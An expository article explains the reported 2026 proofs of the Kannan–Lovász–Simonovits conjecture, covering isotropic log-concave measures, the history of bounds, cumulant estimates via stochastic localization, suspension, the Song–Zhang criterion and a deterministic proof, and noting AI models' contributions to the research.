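# What the 2026 proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture implies for convex geometry and concentration of measure

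## What does the KLS theorem say, and who proved it?

The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) theorem concerns bottlenecks in high-dimensional convex solids. If a convex solid in n-dimensional space is rescaled until it spreads equally in every direction, then cut into two pieces, the cut surface can be small only if one of the pieces is small too. The bound relating these two sizes does not get weaker as n grows. Ravi Kannan, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits conjectured this in 1995, and three teams proved it almost simultaneously in October 2026.

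The conjecture came out of computer science. A computer can estimate the volume of a high-dimensional convex solid, or pick random points from it, by running a random walk inside it. The walk takes a long time to explore the solid if the solid has a narrow waist. Letwin (2026), in *The KLS Constant is O(log^{1/4} n)*, traces the conjecture to the "localization method" and its use on these random walks. The conjecture has since become just as central to the study of convex bodies and probability for their own sake, because many other questions about high-dimensional shapes depend on it.

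### Convex bodies and log-concave measures

A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, as a ball does but a dumbbell doesn't. A convex body is a convex set in n-dimensional space that is compact (it has finite size and includes its boundary) and has nonempty interior (it isn't flat). The uniform measure on a convex body K is the probability distribution of a random point X that is equally likely to fall in any two parts of K with the same volume.

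The natural setting for the theorem is the class of log-concave measures, which includes the uniform measures on convex bodies and also contains all projections of its members. Uniform measures alone do not have this second property. For example, projecting a solid triangle onto a line gives a measure that is not uniform, because more of the triangle sits above some points of the line than above others. A log-concave measure is a probability measure with density e^(−V), where V is a convex function that may take the value +∞. The density has a single peak or plateau, and far from the centre it falls off at least exponentially fast. For the uniform measure on a convex body, V is constant on the body and infinite outside it. For the standard Gaussian, the bell curve in n dimensions, V is |x|²/2 plus a constant.

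Measures must be put on a common scale before they can be compared. The covariance of a random point X is the n-by-n matrix whose entries record how its coordinates vary together, and it determines the variance of X in every direction. It can be pictured as an ellipsoid, long in the directions where X spreads widely and short where it does not. A measure is isotropic if it has mean zero and its covariance matrix is the identity, so that the ellipsoid is a round ball and X has variance one in every direction. A shift and a linear change of coordinates make any convex body isotropic. The body itself need not be round, since a cube of the right size is also isotropic. Each of the n coordinates contributes one to the average of |X|², so that average is n, and a typical point lies at a distance of about √n from the origin.

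Five examples are enough to test most statements in this subject. In isotropic position they look like this:

| Example | Isotropic version | Largest distance between two points |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | uniform on [−√3, √3]^n | 2√(3n) |
| Euclidean ball | uniform on the ball of radius √(n+2) | 2√(n+2) |
| Regular simplex (the triangle, the tetrahedron and their higher-dimensional relatives) | uniform on the simplex with edge length √(2(n+1)(n+2)) | the edge length, about 1.41·n |
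| Standard Gaussian | independent coordinates, each a bell curve of variance one | infinite |
| Product of centred exponentials | independent coordinates Y − 1, where Y is exponential with mean one | infinite |

The simplex differs from the other two bodies. Most of its volume lies at distance about √n from the centre, as it must, but its vertices are at distance about n. The exponential product is similarly lopsided, since each coordinate is never below −1 but has a long upper tail. These two examples tend to be the hard ones, so a guess based only on cubes and balls can easily be too optimistic.

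### Two ways to measure a bottleneck

Suppose f is a function on the space, and think of its value as the height of a landscape. It is 1-Lipschitz if it changes by at most the distance moved, so that the landscape never has a slope steeper than one. The first coordinate of x is a 1-Lipschitz function, and so is the distance from x to any fixed set. (A locally Lipschitz function only needs some finite limit on its slope near each point, and every smooth function qualifies.)

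The Poincaré constant compares how much the height varies over the whole landscape with how steep the ground is on average. For a measure μ it is the smallest number C_P(μ) such that

Var f ≤ C_P(μ) · E|∇f|²

for every locally Lipschitz f. Here Var f is the variance of f(X), E stands for the mean over the random point X, and |∇f| is the slope. The dumbbell shows what can go wrong. Let f be −1 on one bell and +1 on the other, and let it climb from one value to the other inside the thin bar that joins them. The variance is then close to one, while hardly any of the volume lies on sloping ground, so C_P has to be enormous. The thinner the bar, the larger the constant, and rescaling the dumbbell to be isotropic does not help. Convexity is what rules this shape out.

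The reciprocal 1/C_P(μ) is the spectral gap. Mikulincer and Zadik (2026) explain in *A Dimension-Free Bound for the Isoperimetric Constant of Unconditional Log-Concave Measures* that a measure with density e^(−V) has an associated operator, Lf = −Δf + ⟨∇V, ∇f⟩, which sends constant functions to zero, and that 1/C_P(μ) is the operator's first nonzero eigenvalue. If a drop of ink is released in a sealed container with the shape of the body, it diffuses until it is even everywhere, and the spectral gap is the rate at which the slowest-fading unevenness disappears. A container with a narrow waist has a small gap.

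The Cheeger constant h is the least ratio of boundary measure to the mass of the smaller piece, over all ways to cut the measure in two. If a cut separates a region A from its complement, the boundary measure of A is the probability in a thin layer around A divided by the layer's thickness, in the limit as the thickness goes to zero. For a uniform measure, this is the area of the cut divided by the total volume. Cutting the isotropic cube in half parallel to a face gives a ratio of 1/√3, or about 0.58, in every dimension.

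A small h means a bad bottleneck, so 1/h is a convenient measure of how bad the bottleneck is. The KLS constant ψ_n is the largest value of 1/h over all isotropic log-concave measures in dimension n. Researchers spent three decades trying to bound ψ_n.

### The theorem in three forms

A universal constant is a number that depends neither on the dimension nor on the measure. The usual notation is c for a small constant and C for a large one, and their values may change from line to line. The KLS theorem has three equivalent forms, each of which holds for every dimension n and every isotropic log-concave measure μ.

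As a statement about cuts (isoperimetry), it reads

boundary measure of A ≥ c · min(μ(A), 1 − μ(A)) for every region A with a smooth boundary,

which is the same as ψ_n ≤ C. As a Poincaré inequality, it reads

Var f ≤ C · E|∇f|² for every locally Lipschitz f,

or C_P(μ) ≤ C. And as a statement about exponential concentration, it reads

μ(|f − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−ct) for every 1-Lipschitz f and every t > 0.

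Each of these statements implies the others, though with different constants. This equivalence is not obvious. It is an older result about log-concave measures, which Emanuel Milman put into its general form in 2009. For cuts and the Poincaré inequality, Letwin notes the explicit bounds C_P/4 ≤ 1/h² ≤ πC_P.

The conjecture was originally a question about how to cut a high-dimensional body. Finding the best cut is hopeless in general, because it may be curved in some complicated way, but flat cuts are easy to understand. Quanta Magazine's *Statistics Postdoc Tames Decades-Old Geometry Problem* (2021) describes the 1995 conjecture as saying that, with only flat cuts, the least surface you can expose exceeds the true minimum by no more than a fixed factor, the same for every body in every dimension. In isotropic position every direction has variance one, which determines the least surface a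 flat cut can expose to within a constant factor, so the original question becomes whether ψ_n stays bounded.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, prove that C_P(μ) ≤ 25, and say they have not fully optimized the number. C_P(μ) is also at least one for every isotropic measure, because the function f(x) = x₁ has variance one and slope one. Linear functions are therefore within a factor of 25 of the worst case for the Poincaré inequality.

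Linear functions do not always give the largest ratio of Var f to E|∇f|². Their ratio is 1, while the ratio for f(x) = |x|² is 1/5 on the cube, 1/2 on the Gaussian and 2 on the product of centred exponentials. This f is a quadratic form, meaning a combination of the products x_i·x_j with no linear term. Letwin proved that no quadratic form has a ratio above 2 on any isotropic log-concave measure, so the exponential product attains the maximum for these functions.

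The vertices of the isotropic simplex in 10,000 dimensions are about 14,100 apart, and a 1-Lipschitz function on the simplex can take values that differ by that much. But because its slope is at most one, the bound of 25 implies that its variance is at most 25 and its standard deviation at most 5. The function is therefore almost constant on random points from the simplex. Both conditions on the measure matter. Without isotropy no universal constant could exist, since stretching a body by a factor of ten multiplies its Poincaré constant by a hundred, and without log-concavity the dumbbells are counterexamples.

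### From √n to a constant

Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits proved only that ψ_n is at most of order √n. According to Quanta Magazine, this means that in 100 dimensions the best flat cut might expose about ten times as much surface as the best cut overall. Their bound remained the best available for more than a decade. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan detail the later history. In 2007 Sergey Bobkov showed how to get isoperimetric bounds from the fluctuations of |X|, the distance of a random point from the origin. In 2011 Olivier Guédon and Emanuel Milman estimated those fluctuations well enough to lower the exponent from 1/2 to 5/12. In 2013 Ronen Eldan introduced stochastic localization, a random process that gradually multiplies a measure by Gaussian factors while preserving its average. It lowered the exponent to 1/3, up to a logarithmic factor, and almost all later progress used it.

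Lee and Vempala (2016), in *Eldan's Stochastic Localization and the KLS Hyperplane Conjecture*, proved a bound of n^(1/4). The breakthrough came in November 2020, when Chen (2020), in *An Almost Constant Lower Bound of the Isoperimetric Coefficient*, proved a bound of n^(o(1)). The exponent o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows, so this bound grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Bo'az Klartag and Joseph Lehec improved this to (log n)^5 in 2022, and Arun Jambulapati, Yin Tat Lee and Santosh Vempala lowered the exponent to 3.2226 in the same year. Klartag (2023), in *Logarithmic bounds for isoperimetry and slices of convex sets*, lowered it to 1/2.

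That record lasted about three years. In July 2026 Letwin halved the exponent by using the sharp inequality for quadratic forms in Klartag's argument. On 1 October Song and Zhang (2026), in the first version of *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant*, replaced the power of log n with an expression that grows extremely slowly, and within days the bound no longer depended on n.

| Date | Who | Bound on ψ_n, up to a universal constant factor |
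|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits | √n |
| 2007–2011 | Bobkov; Guédon and Milman | n^(5/12) |
| 2013 | Eldan, with Guédon and Milman's estimate | n^(1/3) · √(log n) |
| December 2016 | Lee and Vempala | n^(1/4) |
| November 2020 | Chen | n^(o(1)) |
| 2022 | Klartag and Lehec | (log n)^5 |
| 2022 | Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala | (log n)^3.2226 |
| 2023 | Klartag | √(log n) |
| July 2026 | Letwin | (log n)^(1/4) |
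| 1 October 2026 | Song and Zhang, version 1 | 4^(log*(n+2)) |
| October 2026 | Song and Zhang, version 2; Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec; Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan | 1 (a constant) |

The symbol log* in the second-to-last row stands for the iterated logarithm, which is the number of times the natural logarithm must be applied to a number before the result is no larger than one. For a million, the successive values are roughly 13.8, 2.6 and 0.97, so log* of a million is 3. It becomes 4 a little before four million and stays at 4 until the number has more than 1.6 million digits.

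So for any dimension that could come up in practice, 4^(log*(n+2)) is at most 256. This does not improve on Letwin's bound in any dimension one could write down. If we set the unknown constant factors to one, Letwin's (log n)^(1/4) is less than 2 when n is a million, and it exceeds Song and Zhang's expression only when n has several hundred billion digits. By 2026, KLS was a question about how the bound grows as n tends to infinity.

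The question was whether the growth with the dimension n was real or an artefact of the methods, and only a bound independent of n could settle it. A better numerical bound in a particular dimension, even one million, was not needed.

The conjecture had already been proved for some families of measures. Letwin lists the unit balls of the ℓ_p norms, which include the cube and the Euclidean ball, and large classes of generalized Orlicz balls. The most substantial special case was proved at almost the same time as the full theorem. It concerns unconditional measures, whose density stays the same when you flip the sign of any coordinate. The cube, the ball and the Gaussian from the list of examples have this symmetry (with the coordinate axes parallel to the cube's edges), while the simplex and the centred exponentials do not. For isotropic unconditional log-concave measures, Klartag showed in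 2009 that C_P is at most of order (log n)². Mikulincer and Zadik, in a paper dated 1 October 2026, proved that it is at most a universal constant. A naive reading of their argument gives a constant of about 10^12, though they report preliminary calculations that suggest 8 might be possible, and no constant below 2 can work. The general theorem now covers their case with a constant of 25. Their method remains of interest because it is quite different, and because a constant of 8 would improve on 25 for unconditional measures.

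### Who proved it

Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang submitted version 1 of their paper, with the log* bound, on 1 October 2026. On 4 October they replaced it with a 140-page version 2, in which they prove that ψ_n ≤ C and C_P(μ) ≤ C′ for universal constants C and C′.

On the same day, 4 October, Pierre Bizeul, Bo'az Klartag and Joseph Lehec submitted a proof that uses Song and Zhang's work. The abstract of *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovasz-Simonovits conjecture* (2026) describes the crucial step as a "very recent criterion from Song and Zhang". The criterion, which comes from version 1, concerns how a function's average changes when one tilts the measure, that is, multiplies its density by an exponential factor that favours one direction.

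Krishnakumar Balasubramanian and Shiva Kasiviswanathan were already finishing their manuscript when version 1 appeared, and they describe the other two constant bounds as concurrent with theirs. Their earlier argument gave a bound that still grew very slowly with the dimension, as the fourth root of the iterated logarithm. Their final proof avoids stochastic localization and gives the explicit constant 25. It relies on recent work by others, especially Letwin's inequality for quadratic forms and a paper by Chen and Klartag from earlier in 2026 that uses methods similar to Letwin's.

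It seems fair to credit Song and Zhang with the first near-solution and the criterion that another team used to finish, and to treat the constant bound as a simultaneous result of three teams. Shorter accounts tend to leave out these distinctions. Zhang's post for Microsoft Research, *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics* (21 October 2026), credits the proof to two researchers, including Zhang, who works in the company's Machine Learning and Optimization group. The post describes the best earlier result as a July 2026 bound that still grew slowly with the dimension, which matches Letwin's.

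AI models did a good deal of the mathematics in several of these papers. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan report that they proposed the overall strategy themselves, and that in long exchanges with several models, AI helped develop the main estimates and suggested the family of polynomials that organizes the argument. Mikulincer and Zadik attribute the core ideas of their proof to AI. After three weeks on a different approach, the model produced the new method unprompted and had a complete sketch four days later. Mikulincer and Zadik then spent several weeks checking and simplifying it. Letwin credits ChatGPT 5.6 Pro with pointing out a special case of the key estimate and writing the technical arguments in the appendix.

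## How do the proofs remove the dependence on dimension?

By July 2026 the bound on ψ_n was down to (log n)^(1/4), and the method behind it had reached its limit. That method relies on Eldan's stochastic localization. Klartag and Lehec (2026), in *A note on slicing*, set the process up as a problem of noisy observation. Suppose someone draws a random point X from a log-concave measure μ and keeps it secret. An observer sees only the path θ_t = tX + W_t, where W_t is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk that starts at zero. The signal tX grows in proportion to the time t and the noise only like √t, so the observer gradually finds out where X is. Let μ_t be the distribution of X given everything the observer has seen up to time t. Its density is the density of μ multiplied by

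exp(⟨θ_t, x⟩ − t|x|²/2)

and by a constant that restores the total mass to one. Averaged over the noise and the hidden point, μ_t gives each region the same mass as μ does, since new evidence doesn't shift beliefs in any predictable direction.

Because the density of μ_t contains the factor exp(−t|x|²/2), the Brascamp–Lieb inequality bounds the Poincaré constant of μ_t by 1/t in every dimension. The hard part is using this bound to control the Poincaré constant of μ itself. Researchers up to Letwin did so by controlling the covariance matrix of μ_t, especially its largest eigenvalue, which is the largest variance in any direction. The changes in this matrix depend on the third moments of μ_t, and Klartag's 2023 argument bounds C_P by a constant times √(log n) times κ_3, which measures how large those third moments can be. Once κ_3 had a universal bound, only the factor √(log n) still depended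 on the dimension.

The October proofs remove the dependence on dimension by controlling much more than the covariance of μ_t. Klartag and Lehec point out that all three establish, in different forms, a dimension-free bound on cumulants of every order. Better estimates of the covariance would not have been enough, because its largest eigenvalue reaches the order of log n at some time t for some measures with independent coordinates, even though their Poincaré constant is the same in every dimension.

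### Third cumulants, the input

The cumulant tensor κ_m is the m-th derivative at z = 0 of Λ(z) = log E[e^⟨z,X⟩], where z is a vector. It is an array with m indices, each running from 1 to n. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the covariance matrix, and, if the mean is zero, the third is the array of averages E[X_i X_j X_k]. The standard Gaussian has Λ(z) = |z|²/2, so its third and higher cumulants are zero. For a non-Gaussian measure, the higher cumulants describe how it differs from a Gaussian.

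Putting a unit vector u into one slot of κ_m leaves an array κ_m(u) with n^(m−1) entries, and |κ_m(u)|² is the sum of their squares. In 1,000 dimensions, κ_4(u) has a billion entries. Facts about one-dimensional log-concave variables limit each entry separately, but adding up those limits gives a bound on |κ_m(u)|² that grows with n, and the proofs need one that does not.

At order three such a bound was already available. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026), in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, derive it from Letwin's inequality for quadratic forms, which in isotropic position reads

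Var⟨MX, X⟩ ≤ 8|M|² for every symmetric matrix M.

The number ⟨κ_3(u), M⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries, is the covariance of ⟨X, u⟩ and ⟨MX, X⟩. The first of these variables has variance one and the second has variance at most 8|M|². A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, so ⟨κ_3(u), M⟩ ≤ √8·|M|. Choosing M = κ_3(u) turns the left side into |κ_3(u)|² and gives

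|κ_3(u)|² ≤ 8 for every unit vector u.

Bizeul and colleagues write this as R_3 ≤ 8 Id, where R_m is the matrix with ⟨R_m u, u⟩ = |κ_m(u)|².

If M is the identity matrix, the inequality for quadratic forms becomes Var|X|² ≤ 8n, which is the thin-shell theorem. The proofs therefore use a strengthened form of the thin-shell theorem as an input. KLS immediately implies a thin-shell bound, by the Poincaré inequality for |x|², but these proofs of KLS do not give an independent proof of the thin-shell theorem.

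### From each order to the next

Bizeul and colleagues handle the higher cumulants with Eldan's original version of localization, in which the observer gains information at a rate that depends on what they already know. If A_t is the covariance of μ_t, the quadratic part of the Gaussian factor grows at the rate A_t^(−1), so the observer learns equally fast in every direction relative to the uncertainty remaining there. The average of A_t is then exactly e^(−t) Id.

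Over a short time the new evidence multiplies the density by a factor e^⟨h,x⟩, where h is a small random vector, together with a much weaker Gaussian factor. Multiplying by e^⟨h,x⟩ replaces Λ(z) by Λ(z + h) − Λ(h). The m-th derivative at zero therefore changes by roughly κ_(m+1) with h in one slot. Written out in full, with B_t for a Brownian motion, the equation is

dκ_m = κ_(m+1)(·, …, ·, A_t^(−1/2) dB_t) − (m κ_m + L_m) dt,

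where L_m is a sum of products of two cumulants of orders between 3 and m − 1. So the random part of the movement of κ_m is the next cumulant.

Random movement raises the average square of a quantity. For example, if a walker takes random steps of length σ to the left or right, the average squared distance from the start grows by σ² per step. Let e_m(t) be the average over the noise of |κ_m(u)|² for the measure μ_t, after rescaling the other m − 1 slots by the current covariance. The random term makes e_m rise at the rate e_(m+1). The remaining terms can offset some of this rise, partly because the rescaling itself changes, but the third-cumulant bound limits that change. Bizeul and colleagues show that e_m still rises at a rate of at least e_(m+1)/2, up to a loss of at most C m² e_m and a contribution from L_m.

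The measure μ_t shrinks towards a single point, and e_m dies away with it. But a quantity that starts at e_m(0), receives e_(m+1) along the way and still ends at zero must have lost at least that much to the other terms. Integrating over all time turns this into

e_m(0) + ½∫e_(m+1) ≤ C m² ∫e_m + 2 (∫e_m)^(1/2) (∫ℓ_m)^(1/2),

where ℓ_m is the average squared size of L_m with u in one slot. This single inequality bounds the cumulant of order m for the original measure, and also bounds the time integral for order m + 1, which is just what the next step of an induction requires.

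The induction claim is that the left side is at most

b_m = K^(m−1) ((m−1)!)²

for a universal constant K. At m = 2 the left side is at most 1 + ½·8 = 5, because e_2(0) = 1 and e_3(t) ≤ 8e^(−t). So any K of at least 5 will do to start.

For the step to order m, the previous step provides ∫e_m ≤ 2b_(m−1). The sum L_m has one group of terms for each way of splitting the orders, indexed by a = 2, …, m − 2, and each group contains (m−1)!/((a−1)!(m−a)!) products. By the earlier steps each product contributes at most √(2·b_a·b_(m−a+1)). The factorials in b_a and b_(m−a+1) cancel those in the denominator, and every group contributes at most √(2·b_m), whatever a is. There are m − 3 groups. The right side of the inequality is then at most

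b_m · [ (2C/K)·m²/(m−1)² + (4/√K)·(m−3)/(m−1) ].

For m ≥ 3, the first term in the bracket is at most one half if K ≥ 9C, and the second is at most one half if K ≥ 64. These two bounds complete the induction. The estimates in the paper allow C = 16, so K = 144 is large enough.

The argument uses log-concavity through the measures μ_t. Each μ_t is log-concave and becomes isotropic after a shift and a rescaling, so the bounds already proved apply to it at every time t. The induction therefore has to treat all isotropic log-concave measures together.

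### The cumulant bound as a theorem

Every isotropic log-concave measure, in every dimension, therefore satisfies

|κ_m(u)|² ≤ K^(m−1) ((m−1)!)² for all m ≥ 2 and all unit vectors u.

In the notation above, this bound is R_m ≤ K^(m−1)((m−1)!)² Id. Klartag and Lehec state it more loosely as κ_m ≤ (Cm)^m, where κ_m now means the largest |κ_m(u)| over unit vectors u. This follows because (m−1)! is less than m^m.

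The result is interesting apart from its role in the proof because it bounds the sum of the squares of all n^(m−1) entries, which is new. A bound of the same kind was already known, and is easy to prove, when u occupies all m slots, since it then concerns only the one-dimensional variable ⟨X, u⟩.

The centred exponential shows how close the bound comes to the truth. If Y is exponential with mean one and X = Y − 1, then the mean of e^(zX) is e^(−z)/(1 − z) for z < 1, and

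Λ(z) = −z − log(1 − z) = z²/2 + z³/3 + z⁴/4 + …

The m-th derivative at zero is m!/m = (m−1)!, so the cumulants from the second onwards are 1, 2, 6, 24, .... For n independent copies, only the diagonal entries of κ_m are nonzero. The array κ_m(u) has the entries (m−1)!·u_i, so |κ_m(u)| is exactly (m−1)! for every unit vector u, in every dimension. No proof could therefore replace the factorial with anything that grows more slowly. Only the constant K can be improved, and by a lot. At order four, K = 144 gives an upper bound of 10,368 on |κ_4(u)|, while the coefficient bounds of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan give 33, and the value for the exponential product is 6.

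### From linear functions to all functions

Cumulants describe the measure, whereas a Poincaré inequality is about every function on it. Exponential tilts connect the two. For a vector z, the tilt μ_z has the density of μ multiplied by e^⟨z,x⟩ and rescaled to total mass one. Given a function f, let

F_f(z) = the average of f under μ_z.

Tilting a standard Gaussian by z merely shifts it by z, so there F_f(z) is the mean of f(X + z). Tilting the exponential variable Y multiplies e^(−y) by e^(zy), which gives another exponential variable with mean 1/(1 − z). For the linear function f(x) = x on the centred exponential this makes

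F_f(z) = 1/(1 − z) − 1 = z + z² + z³ + …,

with every Taylor coefficient equal to one.

In n dimensions, the degree-d Taylor coefficient of F_f is a tensor T_d f, the d-th derivative of F_f at zero divided by d!. If f is the linear function ⟨u, x⟩, then F_f is the derivative of Λ in the direction u, and T_d f = κ_(d+1)(u)/d!. The cumulant bound thus becomes |T_d f| ≤ K^(d/2)·‖f‖ for linear f, where ‖f‖² is the mean of f². The proof requires the same bound for every f.

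Bizeul and colleagues remove the dependence on dimension with a technique they call suspension, which turns f into a coordinate because coordinates are linear functions. Simply adding f(X) to X as one more coordinate fails because the pair (f(X), X) lies on a curved surface and has no log-concave density. Suspension avoids this problem by averaging over many copies. Bizeul and colleagues report that ChatGPT found most of the proofs and mathematical ideas in their paper, with the notable exception of suspension, which was their own idea.

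Take a smooth f with mean zero, variance one, bounded second derivatives and no correlation with any linear function. Take N independent copies X_1, …, X_N of X, and add a single coordinate

S = ( (f(X_1) + … + f(X_N))/√N + η ) / σ.

Here η is a small independent noise with density (β/2)e^(−β|s|), and σ² = 1 + 2/β² makes the variance of S equal to one. The point (S, X_1, …, X_N) lies in Nn + 1 dimensions, and its density is, up to a constant,

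exp( −V(x_1) − … − V(x_N) − β|σs − (f(x_1) + … + f(x_N))/√N| ).

Since an absolute value is the larger of a quantity and its negative, minus the exponent is the larger of two functions. Each depends on the copy x_i only through V(x_i) ± (β/√N)·f(x_i). The proof can assume that V has curvature at least some a > 0 in every direction, because measures with this property approximate all the others. For large N, the curvature of (β/√N)·f is too small to cancel that of V, so both functions are convex, and so is the larger of the two. The new measure is therefore log-concave, however far f is from convex, and the conditions on f make the measure isotropic.

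The proof then uses its cumulant of order d + 1, with one slot in the new coordinate S and the other d slots in the old ones. The derivative of the new Λ in the direction of S is the sum of F_f(z_1), …, F_f(z_N), divided by σ√N. Differentiating further gives d!·T_d f/(σ√N) if all d slots belong to the same copy, and zero otherwise. Each of the N copies contributes (d!)²|T_d f|²/(σ²N) to the sum of squares, so the total is (d!)²|T_d f|²/σ², which does not depend on N. By the cumulant bound, this total is at most K^d(d!)². As the noise shrinks, σ tends to one, which gives |T_d f| ≤ K^(d/2). Splitting a general f into a constant, a linear part and a remainder weakens the bound by a factor of at most √2.

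This step would fail if the cumulant bound grew with the dimension. The number of copies N depends on how strongly f bends and on the auxiliary curvature a, and has no upper limit, so even a bound growing like the iterated logarithm would tend to infinity as N increases.

### The Song–Zhang criterion

The remaining step uses a criterion of Song and Zhang, as presented by Bizeul and colleagues, to bound the spectral gap using the Taylor coefficients. If |T_d f| ≤ R^d·‖f‖ for every function f and every degree d ≥ 1, then C_P(μ) ≤ CR² for a universal constant C. The suspension argument shows that this condition holds with R = √(2K).

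The proof works with the function that comes closest to violating the Poincaré inequality. Let L be the Laplace operator of μ and f its first nonconstant eigenfunction, so that Lf = λf with λ = 1/C_P. If f is normalized to have mean zero and variance one, its energy, the mean of |∇f|², is λ. The proof must rule out a tiny λ, which would mean that f has variance one even though its mean squared gradient is close to zero.

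Start with h_1 = f and repeat the following operation. Take the gradient of h_i, subtract its mean, apply the inverse of L to each component, and multiply by a number α_(i+1) chosen so that the energy of the result h_(i+1) equals the mean square of the centred gradient. Each round adds an index, so h_2 has vector values, h_3 has matrix values, and so on. Energy disappears only when one subtracts the mean, and the loss in round i is

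p_i = |E∇h_i|².

This can be worked out by hand for the standard Gaussian. The function f(x) = x has energy 1. Its gradient is the constant 1, so subtracting the gradient's mean removes all the energy in the first round. The function (x² − 1)/√2 is an eigenfunction, but not the first. Its gradient, √2·x, has mean zero and mean square 2, so the first round removes no energy. The second round starts with √2·x and removes all of it. A polynomial eigenfunction of degree d on the Gaussian loses no energy until round d, so the losses occur later for more complicated functions.

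For a general log-concave measure with auxiliary curvature a > 0, all the energy is also eventually lost. If N is the first round after which less than half of it remains, the losses through round N total more than λ/2.

The other half of the argument is an upper bound on the same losses. It comes from a short identity, which follows from integration by parts under the tilted measure:

F_(Lu)(z) = ⟨z, F_(∇u)(z)⟩.

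Comparing terms of first order in z shows that E∇u is the first Taylor coefficient of Lu. The loss p_i is therefore α_i² times the square of the first Taylor coefficient of the previous centred gradient. Until half the energy is gone, α_i² is at most 2λ. Let S_d be the sum over the rounds of the squared Taylor coefficients of degree d of the centred gradients, for all i up to N − d. The losses then total at most

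λ² + 2λ·S_1.

The Taylor hypothesis limits each term in S_1 to λR². Adding these limits gives nothing, though, because N could be enormous.

Song and Zhang get around this by going backwards. Comparing terms of higher order in the same identity shows that going back one round raises the Taylor degree by one, at the price of a factor α_i, whose square is at most 2λ. Going back d rounds turns degree d into degree 2d and produces

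S_d ≤ (Cλ)^d·S_(2d) + 4d·C^d·λ·R^(2d).

The proof uses this for d = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The sum S_d is empty once d reaches N, so the chain stops, and the final estimate doesn't depend on the number of rounds. If λR² were at most 1/(100C²), the accumulated terms would sum to less than 4·(1/100 + 2/100² + 3/100³ + …), which is below 1/20. The losses would then total less than λ(1/100 + 1/10), well below the λ/2 that must be lost. Hence λR² > 1/(100C²), which means C_P < 100C²R².

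Taylor tensors are symmetric in their indices, but the functions h_i are generally not, and the backward steps determine only a symmetrized version of each tensor. Recovering the full tensor from that version introduces an error measured by how asymmetric the centred gradients are. This is the only point in the criterion that relies substantially on log-concavity. The mean square of Lh_i starts at λ² and, because V is convex, falls in each round by at least the amount of asymmetry that appears. The total asymmetry over all rounds is therefore at most λ², which accounts for part of the last term in the inequality for S_d.

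### A proof without a random process

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan obtain C_P ≤ 25 by a deterministic argument that treats the Poincaré inequality as a question about integration, namely how large a function recovered from its gradient can be. Let b be the mean of ∇f, and let v = ∇f − b. Then f minus its mean equals b·x + Jv, where J is centred integration, which takes a mean-zero gradient field to the mean-zero function with that gradient. In isotropic position, b·x has size |b|. The triangle inequality and Cauchy–Schwarz then give C_P ≤ 1 + ‖J‖², where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can increase the size of its input. The bound C_P ≤ 25 follows if ‖J‖² ≤ 24.

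They first study what happens when one starts from a constant and keeps integrating. In one dimension, integrating 1 gives x plus a constant, and the constant is zero because X has mean zero. Integrating x gives x²/2 plus a constant, which must be −1/2 because X² has mean one. The next integral is x³/6 − x/2 plus a constant, and centring it brings in the third moment of the measure. The sequence so far is

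1, x, (x² − 1)/2, (x³ − 3x − E X³)/6.

These are the Appell polynomials, divided by factorials. Each is the derivative of the next, and all but the first have mean zero. For the Gaussian they are the Hermite polynomials, again divided by factorials. In n dimensions the same procedure starts from a constant tensor, and c_d is the largest possible size of a polynomial of degree d when the tensor has size one.

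| Degree d | Mean square under the Gaussian | Mean square under the centred exponential | Bound on c_d² for every isotropic log-concave measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 6 | 30.25 |
| 4 | 1/24 | 20 | about 675 |

For the exponential distribution, the mean squares are the central binomial coefficients 1, 2, 6, 20, 70, …, whose successive ratios approach 4, the distribution's Poincaré constant. Under the general bound, c_d² grows by a factor of at most 22.3 per degree from degree three on. If KLS is true, c_d² must grow at most geometrically, because each further integration multiplies the mean square by at most C_P, so c_d² ≤ C_P^(d−1).

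The numbers c_d also link this proof to the other one. The average of f times the Appell polynomials of degree d is the d-th derivative of F_f at zero. So c_d is the best constant in |T_d f| ≤ c_d·‖f‖, and the bounds in the table are exactly those the Song–Zhang criterion requires. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove these bounds without localization or suspension, and then use them differently.

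Their proof of these bounds is again an induction on the degree. The bound at degree two is Letwin's inequality, so here too the quadratic-form bound is an input. Suppose the bounds hold up to degree k, and consider the quotient

|D^(k+1) F_f(0)|² / φ(|D^k F_f(0)|²/h_k)

for functions with ‖f‖ = 1, where D^k stands for the k-th derivative, h_k is the known bound on |D^k F_f(0)|² and φ is a decreasing concave function that they construct for the purpose. They maximize this quotient over the measure and the function f together. In a fixed dimension a maximizing pair exists by compactness, and the constants from the compactness argument do not enter the final bound.

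At the maximum, no small permitted change can raise the quotient. Multiplying the density by e^⟨θ,x⟩ or e^(−s|x|²/2) is permitted because both factors preserve log-concavity. Stochastic localization uses the same two factors, but applies them along a random path instead of by an infinitesimal amount at one measure. The resulting inequality contains a cumulant of order k + 2, one order beyond what the induction has established. Maximizing over the measure alone would leave this unknown term in place, but the quotient is also maximized over f, so adding a small multiple of a linear function to f doesn't change the quotient to first order. This gives an equation in which the cumulants of orders k + 1 and k + 2 appear in the same proportions as in the inequality. Substituting the equation into the inequality eliminates the unknown cumulant and gives the bound for degree k + 1.

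These bounds cover repeated integration starting from constants, while J acts on every gradient field with mean zero. A curvature comparison closes the gap. Extend J to tensor fields of all orders, let J* be its adjoint (the analogue of a transposed matrix), and write J_c for centred integration of constants. If V has curvature at least a, then for every field v,

‖Jv‖² ≤ ‖J*v‖² + ‖J_c*v‖²,

and the inequality has some room to spare, in an amount that depends on a. To prove it, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan apply a weighted divergence to a field of derivatives and bound the part of the result that is not itself such a field. The convexity of V makes this possible, with an estimate that is equally good at every tensor order.

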